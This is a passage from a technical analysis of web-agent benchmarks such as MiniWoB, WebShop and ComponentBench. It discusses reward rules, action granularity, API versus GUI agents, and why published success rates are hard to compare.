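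Substitutes like this are probably common. Yao and colleagues tested an agent that had access to the reward and could try every product and option in the search results. When it searched with the plain instruction, it earned full reward 85.4% of the time, even though the worker's product was missing from the results more than half the time. If those figures apply to similar instructions, a different product must have earned full reward in at least a third of the tasks.

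The program can also be too strict. Another logged instruction was only for kosher sea salt under 40 dollars. The agent bought kosher sea salt for 6.99 dollars but earned 0.5, because the product's list lacked the hidden attribute behind the request. When Yao and colleagues re-scored 100 expert purchases by hand and accepted synonyms, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9. Yang describes a revised scoring program that recognises similar words and gives 87.7 on the same comparison. Most published results use the original reward, so some of the purchases they count as failures were good ones.

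### What the task demands

An agent has to write queries that suit a keyword search engine. The guidelines for human participants advised them to "hack the search engine a little bit". For a size 9.5 rubber-soled hiking shoe made of lightweight vinyl acetate, the guidelines recommended starting with "rubber soled hiking shoe vinyl acetate" and, if the results were poor, trying "lightweight climbing shoe vinyl", which leaves out several details and replaces "hiking" with "climbing". But cutting the wrong words is harmful. In *SkillPyramid* (2026), where agents build reusable skills from past episodes, some of the general strategies led to queries without rare but essential words, and the search returned similar products that didn't meet a requirement.

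Then the agent has to match loose wording to exact labels. It has to match "puffy soles" to soft soles, and "5xl" to a button that reads "5x-large". *SkillPyramid* found agents that searched, browsed and bought in the right order but picked the wrong size, colour or variant. *HiPlan* (2025) describes an agent that had to buy a 6.76-fluid-ounce product but skipped the options and bought the default size. Some labels are so unusual that an agent could use them to find the product while ignoring the rest of the instruction, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", which Yao and colleagues mention.

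WebShop tasks also require agents to compare products, which they often avoid doing. *HiPlan* reports that agents overlooked good candidates they had seen early in an episode. In an example from *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024), an agent bought the first product on the first page and earned a reward of 0.67.

Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop searching and buy. It gets no reward until it buys, and it can't undo a purchase. Buying too early risks missing a requirement, while searching too long can use up the steps. The reward includes no bonus for a cheaper product or a quicker purchase, so the best policy is to buy as soon as a product meets every requirement, although it is difficult to know when one does.

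*Hierarchical Prompting Assists Large Language Model on Web Navigation* (2023) gives an example of this decision. An agent looking for window coverings bought a product that didn't meet every requirement. Another agent, which had a separate prompt to summarise each page in light of the instruction, noticed that the first product didn't come in the right colour, searched again and bought one that met the requirements.

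*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically revises an agent's harness, and it reports both kinds of mistake. Early on, most failures came from agents that kept rewriting queries or paging through results without buying anything. After the revisions reduced these loops, the largest share of failures (46%) came from buying the wrong product. In these cases, the agent chose a product from the wrong category or accepted a weak match before looking at the alternatives.

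## What differs between the two kinds of test besides difficulty?

WebShop is harder than most of MiniWoB, but the two tests also differ in at least five other ways.

| | MiniWoB | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| What one action does | Clicks, presses a key or types some text | Runs a whole search, or presses a button by name |
| What the instruction gives | Usually the exact elements and values to use | A description of a product and a price limit |
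| Pages | One small page | Four types of page, which the agent may revisit |
| Irrelevant content | Little, as a typical page has 10 to 50 elements | A lot, as each search returns 50 products |
| Reward | Usually pass or fail | The share of the requirements that the purchase meets |

When Furuta and colleagues' method reached 94.2% on one test and 45.0% on the other, any of these differences could have contributed.

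The differences are also less clear-cut than the table suggests. WebShop's irrelevant content is almost all products. In simple mode, the agent must choose between similar products but never has to find the Buy button in a long list of page elements. The rewards overlap too. On the three flight search tasks in the Farama Foundation's list, the reward is the fraction of requested details the agent got right, which is close to WebShop's rule. WebShop also has a success rate that is pass or fail.

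### How much one action does

Yao and colleagues argued that mouse clicks and keystrokes made MiniWoB hard to scale up in size or difficulty. They gave WebShop search and choose actions instead, which they argued would transfer more easily to real sites. WebShop's HTML mode would allow an agent to work from raw pixels, but they thought this gave "a very low-level non-semantic action space".

Pham-Dinh and colleagues describe a unit between a single click and a complete task. They use the terms "macro" and "primitive" for it, and we can call it a base task. A base task has one purpose and ends in a state that a single check can verify. It can't be split into smaller base tasks, only into individual clicks and keystrokes. Searching by keyword and choosing an option from a menu are both base tasks.

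A base task, such as clicking a button, is often the whole test in MiniWoB but only a single action in WebShop, where the shop's software carries it out for the agent. WebShop's goals and actions are therefore both higher-level than MiniWoB's, and a high WebShop score is almost no evidence that an agent can click. A WebShop agent can still make an invalid choice, such as naming a button that isn't on the page, but it can't click in the wrong place or type into the wrong box.

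Actions can be more or less high-level. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show several ways to press the same Upvote button in BrowserGym. The agent can click at the point 121 pixels across and 197 down, click element 169, or press Enter on element 169. It can also write Python code that finds the form containing the text "17705" and clicks its first button, which, unlike the other methods, requires some understanding of how the page is built. *LoWAgent*'s actions are slightly higher-level because its numbered elements are links and whole forms, so an agent handles a form as one unit. WebShop's search action is higher-level still.

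### One purchase, written three ways

In one WebShop example, a human participant bought white blackout shades in eight actions. The middle column below shows the same purchase on an ordinary shop page, assuming every page has a search box at the top and the options are in drop-down menus. The last column breaks the purchase into instructions like those in MiniWoB.

| WebShop action | Mouse and keyboard | MiniWoB-like task |
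|---|---|---|
| search[66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades] | Click the search box, type the query, press Enter | Enter "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades" and press Search |
| choose[CALYX shade] | Scroll down, click the title | Click the link "CALYX" |
| choose[Back to Search] | Click the search box | Click into the text box |
| search[66 x 66 blackout shades] | Select the old query, type the new one, press Enter | Enter "66 x 66 blackout shades" and press Search |
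| choose[Milin shade] | Scroll down, click the title | Click the link "Milin" |
| choose[66"w x 66"h] | Open the size menu, click the size | Choose 66"w x 66"h from the list |
| choose[cordless bottom up-blackout-white] | Open the style menu, click the style | Choose "cordless bottom up-blackout-white" from the list |
| choose[Buy] | Scroll to the button, click it | Click the "Buy" button |
| **8 actions** | **17 actions, or 93 if every key press counts** | **8 tasks** |

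Step counts from different benchmarks aren't comparable. One WebShop step does about as much as two mouse or keyboard actions, so a 15-step limit allows about as much shopping as 30 of those actions. Comparing step counts therefore understates how long WebShop episodes are relative to MiniWoB's.

The last column leaves the agent no decisions, because its writer had already chosen what to search for, which product to open and which style label meant white. An agent could pass all eight tasks without knowing what a window shade is. A WebShop agent has to make all of these decisions itself, but it doesn't have to scroll, open a menu or replace the old text in a search box.

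Two of the eight tasks, opening the CALYX shade and going back, also contributed nothing to the purchase, though a MiniWoB-style checker would count both as successes. So an agent can complete every base task it attempts and still make no progress towards the goal. With the better query from the start, the purchase would have taken five WebShop actions, or 11 with a mouse and keyboard.

WebShop also ends when the agent presses Buy. A real shop would then require an address, a delivery method and payment details. Filling in those forms is closer to what MiniWoB tests.

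### Neither test contains the other

WebShop requires planning but only a narrow range of interactions, so an agent that is good at WebShop is not necessarily good at MiniWoB.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to label the base tasks required by each of 15,727 tasks from WebShop, WebArena and two other benchmarks. WebShop supplied 78% of the tasks, and almost all of its labels were for searching and choosing options. None of the labels in the four benchmarks were for dragging, drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. The closest was filtering by price, which some sites do with a slider, and it made up 0.3% of all labels.

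They then measured how evenly each benchmark uses 36 final base tasks. If $p_i$ is the share of a benchmark's labels that belong to base task $i$, the effective number of base tasks is

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

A benchmark that used four base tasks equally often would have $N = 4$, and one that used four but relied mostly on one would have a lower value. WebShop's value is 3.4, despite its thousands of instructions, and WebArena's is 9.6. Because the labels come from the instructions, they leave out incidental actions such as scrolling, so a real shop would require somewhat more variety than the value suggests.

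MiniWoB covers many of the actions missing from WebShop. The Farama Foundation lists nine tasks whose names begin with "drag", and others for sliders, colour wheels, date pickers, drawing and resizing a text box. But none of Shi and colleagues' single-page tasks requires an agent to compare products on different pages or decide whether to search again.

### Four combinations

Actions and goals can each be low-level or high-level, so a test can combine them in four ways. WebArena combines low-level actions with high-level goals. In one of its tasks, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, plan an efficient route and write the route into a file in a code repository. *WebArena-Pro* does the same with 20 applications. In one task, the agent must create a page in a note-taking application that summarises a support ticket from another application and names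 the person responsible for it. Tests on live websites, such as Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks on 136 sites, are also of this kind.

Agents can pursue the same goals with lower-level or higher-level actions. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) describes agents that attempted WebArena's tasks through application programming interfaces (APIs), functions that a website offers to other programs. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2026) gave agents functions for adding products to a cart and checking out. One type of task in that study leaves little to work out, because the instruction gives the address of a product's page and tells the agent to add the product to the cart and check out.

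| | The instruction gives most of the route | The instruction states an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions are clicks, key presses and typing** | Most MiniWoB tasks | WebArena, WebArena-Pro, Online-Mind2Web |
| **One action does a whole operation** | Steiner and colleagues' checkout tasks, with functions | WebShop, and WebArena through APIs |

WebShop has higher-level goals than MiniWoB, which make it harder, and higher-level actions, which make it easier. WebArena raises only the goal level, so comparing it with MiniWoB is a better way to measure how much higher-level goals hurt the performance of an agent that has to do its own clicking.

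A rough measure of a task's goal level is how many of the values the agent has to type or click already appear in the instruction. For MiniWoB's click-button, all of them do. For book-flight, the airports and the date do, but the agent has to choose the flight by price. In buy-ticket, the agent has to find a ticket that matches certain criteria, and in stock-market it has to buy below a given price. These tasks are near the boundary between the two kinds of test. Their instructions state an outcome, as WebShop's do, but everything the agent needs is on one small page, so it doesn't have to write a search query or remember other pages.

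WebArena-Pro has tasks near the boundary too. In one, the agent must set the currency to US dollars and find the fastest one-way economy flight from New York to Los Angeles on a given date, taking the first one shown after sorting by "Fastest" if several tie. Apart from the more realistic site, this task is nearly the same as book-flight, so we can't infer the goal level of every task from its benchmark's usual label.

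### Which actions should agents use?

Benchmark designers fix the action level, but people who build agents have to choose one, and they disagree about which to use. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) describes the basic trade-off. An agent that uses APIs can often handle a complex task with one function call, while an agent that uses a graphical interface has to open menus, type and click. The graphical agent is slower, but it uses the same controls as a person.

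Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents should stop relying on clicks. They propose that websites offer "web verbs", which are functions with defined inputs, structured outputs and documented behaviour. Their example for Google Maps takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. Inside the function, a script types both places into the ordinary page, selects driving and reads the result. The agent sees only the function and can call it from a short program of its own.

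Jiang and colleagues mainly argue that clicking makes tasks take many steps. The effect of a click depends on what is on the page, so an agent has to read the page and decide again after each one. Errors accumulate, the history grows, and every agent has to rediscover the same sequence of clicks. Better models would reduce the errors but not the number of steps. As evidence, they cite IBM's CUGA agent, which succeeded on 61.7% of WebArena tasks overall but only 35.4% of those that involve several sites. This fits the argument, although tasks on several sites also demand more planning and memory.

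In one direct comparison of the two approaches, a user wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to a set of museums. The agent with verbs wrote a loop that added up the distances for each hotel. The browsing agent instead used the length of a single route through the museums as the total. In another example, a user wants seven kinds of furniture with the best overall ratings for at most 1,000 dollars. With three candidates of each kind, there are only 2,187 combinations, which a program can check one by one. The browsing agent picked items in turn until it exceeded the budget, and left some kinds unfilled.

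These examples are weaker evidence against clicking than they appear. Jiang and colleagues point out that no click failed in the Anchorage case. The browsing agent did the wrong calculation. The agent with verbs received clean data and could also write a program to process it. An agent that collected the prices by clicking and then wrote the same program might have chosen the furniture correctly. Jiang and colleagues say that agents with verbs completed all of more than 100 tasks, but the researchers had written the verbs for the sites involved, and they give no success rate for the browsing agent on the same tasks.

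Another approach keeps the existing pages but replaces individual clicks with code. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave a model a terminal and let it write scripts that open a browser, inspect a page and carry out many interactions at once. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 86.7% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, well above the same model when it predicted click coordinates from screenshots. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks across several sites, it scored 60.1%, compared with 33.5% for GPT-5.4 in the ordinary set-up. Some of the gain may have come from other parts of the harness, which summarised the history every 20 steps and required the agent to rerun its final script and check the result before declaring the task finished.

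Steiner and colleagues, at the University of Mannheim, ran a more controlled comparison. They used four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and the same 91 tasks for each of four kinds of agent:

- The HTML agent browsed the shops' ordinary pages, reading the accessibility tree and keeping notes in a short-term memory.
- The RAG agent (for retrieval-augmented generation) queried a search engine that had indexed the text of all the shops' pages, and called functions to buy.
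- The MCP agent called each shop's own functions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to software.
- The NLWeb agent sent questions in ordinary language to each shop, which replied with product data in a shared format.

An agent completed a task only if its set of products exactly matched the correct one. The table gives completion rates with GPT-5, and the average time and tokens per task across GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

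| | HTML | RAG | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 74% | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Find products from a vague description | 60% | 74% | 47% | 53% |
| Find the cheapest suitable offer | 75% | 72% | 69% | 65% |
| Add to cart and check out | 67% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| All tasks | 69% | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Time per task | 367 s | 83 s | 87 s | 81 s |
| Tokens per task | 235,000 | 58,000 | 112,000 | 78,000 |

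The functions helped most with checkout, where the agent knows what to do and only has to carry it out. The HTML agent lost points there because it made navigation and form-filling mistakes. When the hard part was deciding which products fit a vague request, the HTML agent did better than both the MCP and NLWeb agents, and it had the highest completion rate of all when looking for the cheapest offer. Higher-level actions seem to make it much easier for an agent to carry out a task, but they help little with choosing.

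Some of these gaps are small. There were only 19 vague search tasks, so the seven points between HTML and NLWeb amount to one or two tasks. The agents also used different search tools, so clicking wasn't the only difference between them. Steiner and colleagues' headline 11-point advantage over HTML is in average F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct lists of products. With GPT-5, the advantage in completion rate was between 4 and 10 points. The savings in time and tokens are much clearer. The HTML agent averaged 23 steps per task and took more than four times as long as any of the others.

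The main counterargument is that much of the web offers only pages made for people. Steiner and colleagues themselves consider widespread adoption of such interfaces uncertain, because shops would have to build and maintain them. Many sites with APIs let programs search but not complete a task. According to Jiang and colleagues, a travel site may provide flights and prices through an API but offer seat selection and refunds only on its pages. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues add that an agent working through the page needs no special interface, and that a user can watch what it does. Lu and colleagues, who favour scripts, concede that clicks, typing and scrolling "work everywhere a human can work".

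Jiang and colleagues answer that verbs don't depend on a site's cooperation, since outside developers can write and share scripts that operate the existing pages. That would help with popular tasks, but such scripts break when the page changes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sites mark some elements with permanent labels, which would again require their cooperation. Lu and colleagues note that agents would have to test old scripts, detect silent failures, and repair or retire those that no longer work. Until someone repairs a broken script, the agent has to go back to operating a page made for people.

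Both groups also have to decide how much one function should do. Separate functions for search, adding to the cart and checkout let an agent compare products before it buys. A single function for the whole purchase would be quicker but could make comparison impossible. WebShop's designers faced the same choice. If their shop had offered one action that bought whatever best matched a description, every task would have taken one step, and the score would have measured the shop's software more than the agent.

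In *Beyond Browsing*, a hybrid agent that could switch between API calls and browsing within a task did best on WebArena, succeeding on 38.9% of tasks. Agents that used only APIs succeeded on 29.2%, about 15 points more than agents that only browsed. The API-only agents did better on sites with good APIs, such as the code-hosting site GitLab, than on sites with limited ones, such as the Reddit-style forum.

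## Does a near-perfect MiniWoB score mean that basic interaction is solved?

In 2023, *Synapse* reported an average success rate of 99.2% on MiniWoB++ using GPT-3.5, which is weak by current standards. In 2026, Lù and Reddy ran the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro on MiniWoB and got 74.7%. Models are very unlikely to have become worse at clicking buttons in between. The two evaluations used different sets of tasks and gave the model different amounts of help, so neither score by itself is good evidence about whether agents have mastered basic interaction.

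### How the scores rose

The first agents did poorly on most of the tasks. Shi and colleagues' 2017 agent learned by copying about 200 human demonstrations per task and then by trial and error. Humphreys and colleagues later collected its per-task scores, estimating some from charts. The agent scored 100% on click-dialog but 62% on click-button, 28% on click-option, 3% on email-inbox and 0% on book-flight. An agent that learned only by copying people solved just 5% more tasks than one that acted at random.

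In 2018, Liu and colleagues' workflow-guided agent reached 99% or 100% on click-button, click-option and email-inbox. But they attempted only half of the public tasks, and their method still failed on book-flight.

In 2022, Humphreys and colleagues returned to the simple 2017 method and mostly changed the amount of data. Their agent, CC-Net, learned simultaneously from rewards and from 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours of work by 77 people. It averaged 93.5% across 104 tasks, the same as the human participants. Both kinds of training mattered, since imitation alone gave 30.5%, and with a thousandth of the demonstrations CC-Net did no better than an agent trained only on rewards.

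The human baseline of 93.5% is probably well below what a careful, practised person could do. The participants were paid crowdworkers operating a browser over a network, and most had to learn Unix commands for the terminal task. They scored 73% on ticking boxes that match synonyms and 18% on moving-items, where targets disappear. Without moving-items, the human average would be 94.2%. The baseline is also an average score, which isn't quite the same as a success rate because scores can be negative. CC-Net, for example, scored -0.01 on terminal.

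The next agents needed less information or less training. *From Pixels to UI Actions* describes Pix2Act, which sees only screenshots. It learned first from a large part of the same demonstrations, then from successful episodes it found by searching several actions ahead. It averaged 96.2% on 59 tasks. Much of this came from earlier training on converting screenshots of web pages into code. When Pix2Act learned only by copying demonstrations, that earlier training raised its score from 17.1 to 66.5.

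*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) uses existing language models without further training. In its method, recursive criticism and improvement (RCI), the model writes a plan, looks for problems in it and revises it. It then adjusts each action to fit the current page and the format that the harness accepts. Without the format adjustment, success on the simpler tasks fell by 60%. RCI averaged 90.6% with GPT-3.5 and 94.0% with GPT-4.

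*Synapse* also used GPT-3.5, but gave it complete worked solutions and removed irrelevant material from the pages. These changes were enough to solve book-flight, whose page had been too long for RCI.

Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* how much a score can depend on the mix of training data. A small model trained on 347,000 episodes succeeded 85.6% of the time. Adding 77,000 episodes from 16 tasks with too few examples raised its success rate to 94.1%, and then removing half of the episodes from the easy tasks raised it to 95.2%. The resulting model, HTML-T5++, beat the human baseline after its developers had found its weak tasks and trained it further on them.

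| Agent | Preparation for MiniWoB | Tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Net (2022) | 2.4 million demonstrations, plus rewards | 104 | 93.5% |
| Pix2Act (2023) | Up to 1.3 million demonstrations, plus search | 59 | 96.2% |
| RCI with GPT-3.5 (2023) | About 1.3 worked examples per task | 54 | 90.6% |
| *Synapse* with GPT-3.5 (2023) | About 3.5 worked examples per task | 64 | 99.2% |
| HTML-T5++ (2023) | 282,000 episodes | 56 | 95.2% |
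| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in BrowserGym (2024) | General-purpose model | 125 | 69.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in BrowserGym (2026) | General-purpose model | 125 | 74.7% |

### Why the averages are hard to compare

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and an agent succeeds 99% of the time on 90 of them and 30% of the time on the other 10. Its average is 92.1%. If its developers leave out five of the hard tasks, the average rises to 95.4%, and if they leave out all ten, it rises to 99%. An agent that scored 96% on every task would have a higher average than the first agent on the full suite but a lower one on the 90 easier tasks.

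We can put limits on how much this might matter for a real result. If an agent averages $A$ on the $k$ tasks its developers tested and $B$ on the rest of a suite of $n$ tasks, its average on the whole suite is

$$S = \frac{kA + (n-k)B}{n}$$

*Synapse* averages 99.2% on 64 tasks. On the 104 tasks that CC-Net attempted, *Synapse* could average anywhere from 61.0%, if it failed all the untested tasks, to 99.5%, if it passed them all. The true average is probably well inside this range, but we can't narrow it from the published average.

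Going by the published per-task scores, the 64 tasks are about as hard overall as the full 104. People average about 94% on the 64 and CC-Net about 93%, close to their averages on the full set. So *Synapse* did beat the human baseline on the tasks it attempted. But the omitted tasks include many that would have been awkward for an agent of its kind, whose actions were typing, pressing keys, clicking, choosing an option and moving the mouse. Among them are all seven dragging tasks, as well as highlighting text, resizing a text box and using a colour wheel.

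Other researchers also chose tasks for practical reasons. Kim and colleagues excluded book-flight, three date-picking tasks and click-pie because the pages exceeded the model's input limit. They shortened some of the tasks they kept, such as by showing only three to six posts in the social media tasks. But they also added terminal and simple-algebra because CC-Net was weak at them, so they weren't just picking easy tasks. Pix2Act's developers kept the dragging tasks but couldn't support animated ones, or those where people had copied text by highlighting and dragging it.

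The worked examples also matter. For book-flight, *Synapse* gave the model five examples, along with sample code for extracting the relevant flight data from the page. With this help, an agent has to adapt a known solution to new airports and dates, which is easier than working out the form for itself. *Synapse* also solved 16 tasks that had no examples of their own, with almost 100% success. This is better evidence of general skill, although many of the 16 closely resemble tasks that did have examples. For email-inbox, for instance, the examples covered the same inbox with differently worded instructions.

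The same episode can receive different scores in different papers. Five correct checkboxes out of six earn a raw reward of 0.67, which Liu and colleagues would count as a failure (0) and Kim and colleagues as a success (100). Pix2Act's score maps the reward from the range -1 to 1 onto 0 to 100, which would give 83.

Step limits can make some tasks impossible. The largest version of the checkbox task requires the agent to tick up to 12 boxes and then click Submit. Under BrowserGym's suggested limit of 10 steps, an agent that clicks once per step can't finish any instance with 10 or more boxes. BrowserGym's 125 tasks also include the dragging and drawing tasks that RCI and *Synapse* skipped, and its general-purpose agents probably had no worked solutions for each task. These differences would all lower the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, but it is unclear by how much each, because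 nobody seems to have changed them one at a time.

Comparison tables often hide these differences. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues present their table as averages over 56 tasks, but the 93.5% it lists for both people and CC-Net matches their averages over 104 tasks. The table gives *Synapse* 98.5%, while *Synapse* reports 99.2% on 64 tasks. A gap of one or two points between rows in a table like this is close to meaningless.

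### A larger test of single components

MiniWoB's pages date from 2017 and 2018, and modern websites mostly use ready-made components such as date pickers, sliders and filterable tables. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 types of these components, with 30 tasks for each type, or 2,910 in total. The tasks are short, like MiniWoB's, and take a person 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds on average.

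In one task, the page shows three similar small tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent has to filter the Invoices table to show late payments in euros and then click that table's Apply button. It fails if it filters the wrong table or chooses the right filters but doesn't click Apply.

GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task specifications, and Claude Code built the pages, mostly from three widely used component libraries. A person then completed every task twice, which showed that each one was possible and gave a reference speed. The pages hide the target values from the agent. This removes a weakness of MiniWoB, where the DOM contains the answer to some visual tasks.

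Guan and colleagues ran each task in four formats:

- In AX-tree, the agent gets a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and refers to elements by number.
- In Set-of-Marks, the agent gets a screenshot with a number drawn on each interactive element.
- In Pixel, the agent gets only a screenshot and has to give coordinates.
- In Browser-Use, a separate harness supplies screenshots, page structure and extra tools, and allows up to four actions per step.

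Every agent had 20 steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed.

| Format | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 95.2 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| AX-tree | 89.6 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| Set-of-Marks | 87.1 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 54.4 |
| Pixel | 85.4 | 63.3 | 83.8 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 50.5 |

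A single score is misleading. GPT-5 mini, for example, passed 87.0% of tasks with Browser-Use but 48.9% from pixels. The harness accounts for only a small part of this drop, because the accessibility-tree and pixel formats share a harness and the gap between them is still 34 points. The model had mostly learned to operate pages whose elements were listed for it. GPT-5.4 was slightly better with pixels than with the accessibility tree, so the best format depends on the model.

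The best result, 95.2%, is similar to a near-perfect MiniWoB score, but the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of component. Some of the hardest are listed below, with pass rates averaged over the six models and four formats.

| Component | Human steps | Agents' pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resizable table columns | 1.7 | 24.4% |
| Divider between two panes | 1.3 | 38.3% |
| Slider with two handles | 1.9 | 39.9% |
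| Rich text editor | 4.9 | 40.7% |
| Picker for a range of dates and times | 10.5 | 48.9% |
| Cards moved between columns on a board | 1.4 | 52.1% |

Most of these take a person one or two mouse movements. Guan and colleagues found nine component types that people finish in two steps or fewer but agents pass less than 60% of the time. They found none that were hard for people and easy for agents.

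These averages include weak models and unsuitable formats, so they understate what the best set-up can do. Agents passed 72.1% of dragging tasks with the accessibility tree but only 29.7% with Browser-Use, whose page-level actions can't reproduce a real drag on some components. Browser-Use was the best harness by a wide margin on text editors. A developer who picked it for its high overall score would have one of the worst harnesses for a site that relied on dragging.

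MiniWoB has similar gestures, and agents have done well on them. Pix2Act scored 99% on resizing a text box and 100% on one of the slider tasks, but it had trained on those tasks, on pages of a fixed size. *Synapse* scored 98% on a slider task without any dragging action, probably by using the arrow keys. Neither result shows whether an agent can drag a thin column border on an unfamiliar page.

### Why short tasks still go wrong

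One of Guan and colleagues' tasks is to drag a server's load meter to 42%. GPT-5.4 mini, working from pixels, immediately found the right meter and moved it. But the bar was only about 100 pixels wide, so each percentage point was about one pixel. The agent kept making smaller adjustments and ran out of steps at about 28%. A test of grounding alone would have missed this problem, because the agent understood the instruction and found the right element.

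In another task, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from one list to another. The drag itself worked, but the model grabbed the row above and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" as well and never put "Admin" back.

Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed episodes from five models by cause. In about 20%, the agent failed to set a continuous value precisely, as with the load meter. In another 20%, it lost a temporary state, such as a menu that closed before it chose an item. In 11.6%, the agent never pressed the final Apply or Save button, and in 11.2% it acted on the wrong element. Only 3.6% involved the wrong value. More than half of the failures ended with the agent repeating the same action, but this was usually a symptom of one of the other problems.

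The exact shares aren't very reliable. The sorting program started with a default cause for each type of component, so it tended to label a failed slider task a precision error. When GPT-5.4 read the failures of a single model, it attributed 31.6% to wrong elements and 24.1% to missing knowledge of a component's procedure. A second model reviewed 20 cases and changed five labels. Still, misunderstood values were among the least common causes under both methods, at 3.6% and 3.3%.

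A component's surroundings also affect the pass rate. Moderate page clutter lowered it by 14.3 points in the Pixel format but only 0.2 with the accessibility tree, and tighter spacing lowered it by 13.6 and 4.5 points respectively. GPT-5.4 did better from pixels than from the accessibility tree on clean pages (86.1% against 81.6%) but much worse on moderately cluttered ones (72.6% against 82.3%). MiniWoB's tiny pages have little room for clutter, so an agent that depends on screenshots could score very well there and lose its advantage on an ordinary site. MiniWoB also keeps screen size fixed. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark of business software with 136 simple interface tasks and 90 longer ones, runs every task at several screen resolutions to account for this variation.

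An agent can also pass a task but take far too long. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of tasks with Browser-Use, but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person needed, even though each of its steps could contain four actions. The fastest combination of model and format took 3.7 times as long as a person, and GPT-5 mini from pixels took 21.5 times as long. Most published MiniWoB scores would not show this, because they don't account for time.

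Guan and colleagues also built ComponentBench-Core, a harder set of 912 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which they hadn't run on the main set, passed 65.4% of these from pixels. Gemini 3 Flash passed 60.9% from pixels and 84.5% with Browser-Use. Stronger models have come out since, so current pass rates are probably higher. The researchers note that they used general interfaces instead of the companies' own computer-use tools, and that the screenshots showed no mouse cursor, which may have lowered the scores. Neither limitation would explain why dragging a border is so much harder for these agents than clicking a button.

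### What a high score is good for

A near-perfect MiniWoB score is good evidence that an agent and its harness work together at a basic level. The model can read the page format, produce actions that the harness accepts, match a name in the instruction to an element and fill in a simple form. If that agent later fails to buy the right product in a web shop, it is probably not because of a general inability to click or type. Ruling this out is useful, given the 60% drop that Kim and colleagues found from badly formatted actions.

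The evidence is weaker for any single task than for the whole suite. *Synapse* ran 50 episodes per task. An agent with a true success rate of 94% on a task would still pass all 50 about 4.5% of the time, since $0.94^{50} \approx 0.045$. So a perfect score on a task is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, which would matter to someone using the agent every day.

A high score also applies only to the observations, actions and tasks used in the test. If the test left out dragging, the score is no evidence about dragging, and if the agent read the DOM, the score is little evidence about what it could do from screenshots. A low score may not reflect the model's ability, because a tight step limit or a missing action can cause failures that a better model wouldn't fix. A better way to find out whether an agent can operate a modern date picker or slider is to test it on one, in the harness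 it will use.

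## Does a high WebShop score mean that an agent can shop?

In 2022, the best agent that Yao and colleagues trained completed about 29% of WebShop's test tasks. By November 2026, a language model small enough to run on a laptop completed 80.2%, compared with 59.6% for the expert human shoppers of 2022. This doesn't mean that the small model shops better than people, because it had practised thousands of times with the same scoring program, which took points off some of the experts' good purchases. The small model's tasks may also have been easier.

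### The first results

Yao and colleagues tested a fixed rule, with no learning, that pastes the instruction into the search box, opens the first result and buys it without choosing any options. The rule succeeded on only 9.6% of tasks, but its average score was 45.6 out of 100 because the first result often meets some of the requirements.

The WebShop paper reports results for agents trained on 1,012 shopping episodes recorded from people. One language model learned to write search queries, and another learned to pick a button on each page. Together the two models succeeded on 29.1% of 500 test instructions, in a shop with all 1.18 million products. Success meant a reward of exactly 1. Eight human participants averaged 50.0%, and the experts among them averaged 59.6%.

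Learning which buttons to click was harder than learning to write search queries. The success rate fell by nearly two-thirds when the button-picking model had no language pretraining, but by only about three points when the raw instruction was used as the search query.

The agents lost the most on product options such as size and colour. On this part of the reward, the trained agent scored 45.2 out of 100 and the experts 73.9. The experts also explored more, with an average of 11.3 page states per episode compared with 9.4 for the agent.

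Further training by trial and error widened both gaps. The agent visited only 4.5 page states per episode, and its option score fell to 38.9. Its scores for attributes, product type and price all rose, which raised its average score, but its success rate fell to 28.7%. The partial rewards probably encouraged this, since the right product with the wrong option still earns most of the points.

### Scores from 2022 to 2026

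The table below shows how the scores have changed. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) reports the figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the training method GiGPO. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports those for Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the method G2PO. The last two rows come from *Depth Before Breadth*. The number before the "B" in a Qwen model's name is its parameter count in billions.

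The last column follows from the two before it. If $S$ is the average score and $p$ the success rate, both as fractions, the average score on the failed tasks is

$$f = \frac{S - p}{1 - p}$$

| Agent | Preparation for WebShop | Score | Success rate | Score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (2022) | None | 45.6 | 9.6% | 40 |
| Trained agent (2022) | 1,012 human episodes | 59.9 | 29.1% | 43 |
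| Human experts (2022) | Guidelines and a qualifying test | 82.1 | 59.6% | 56 |
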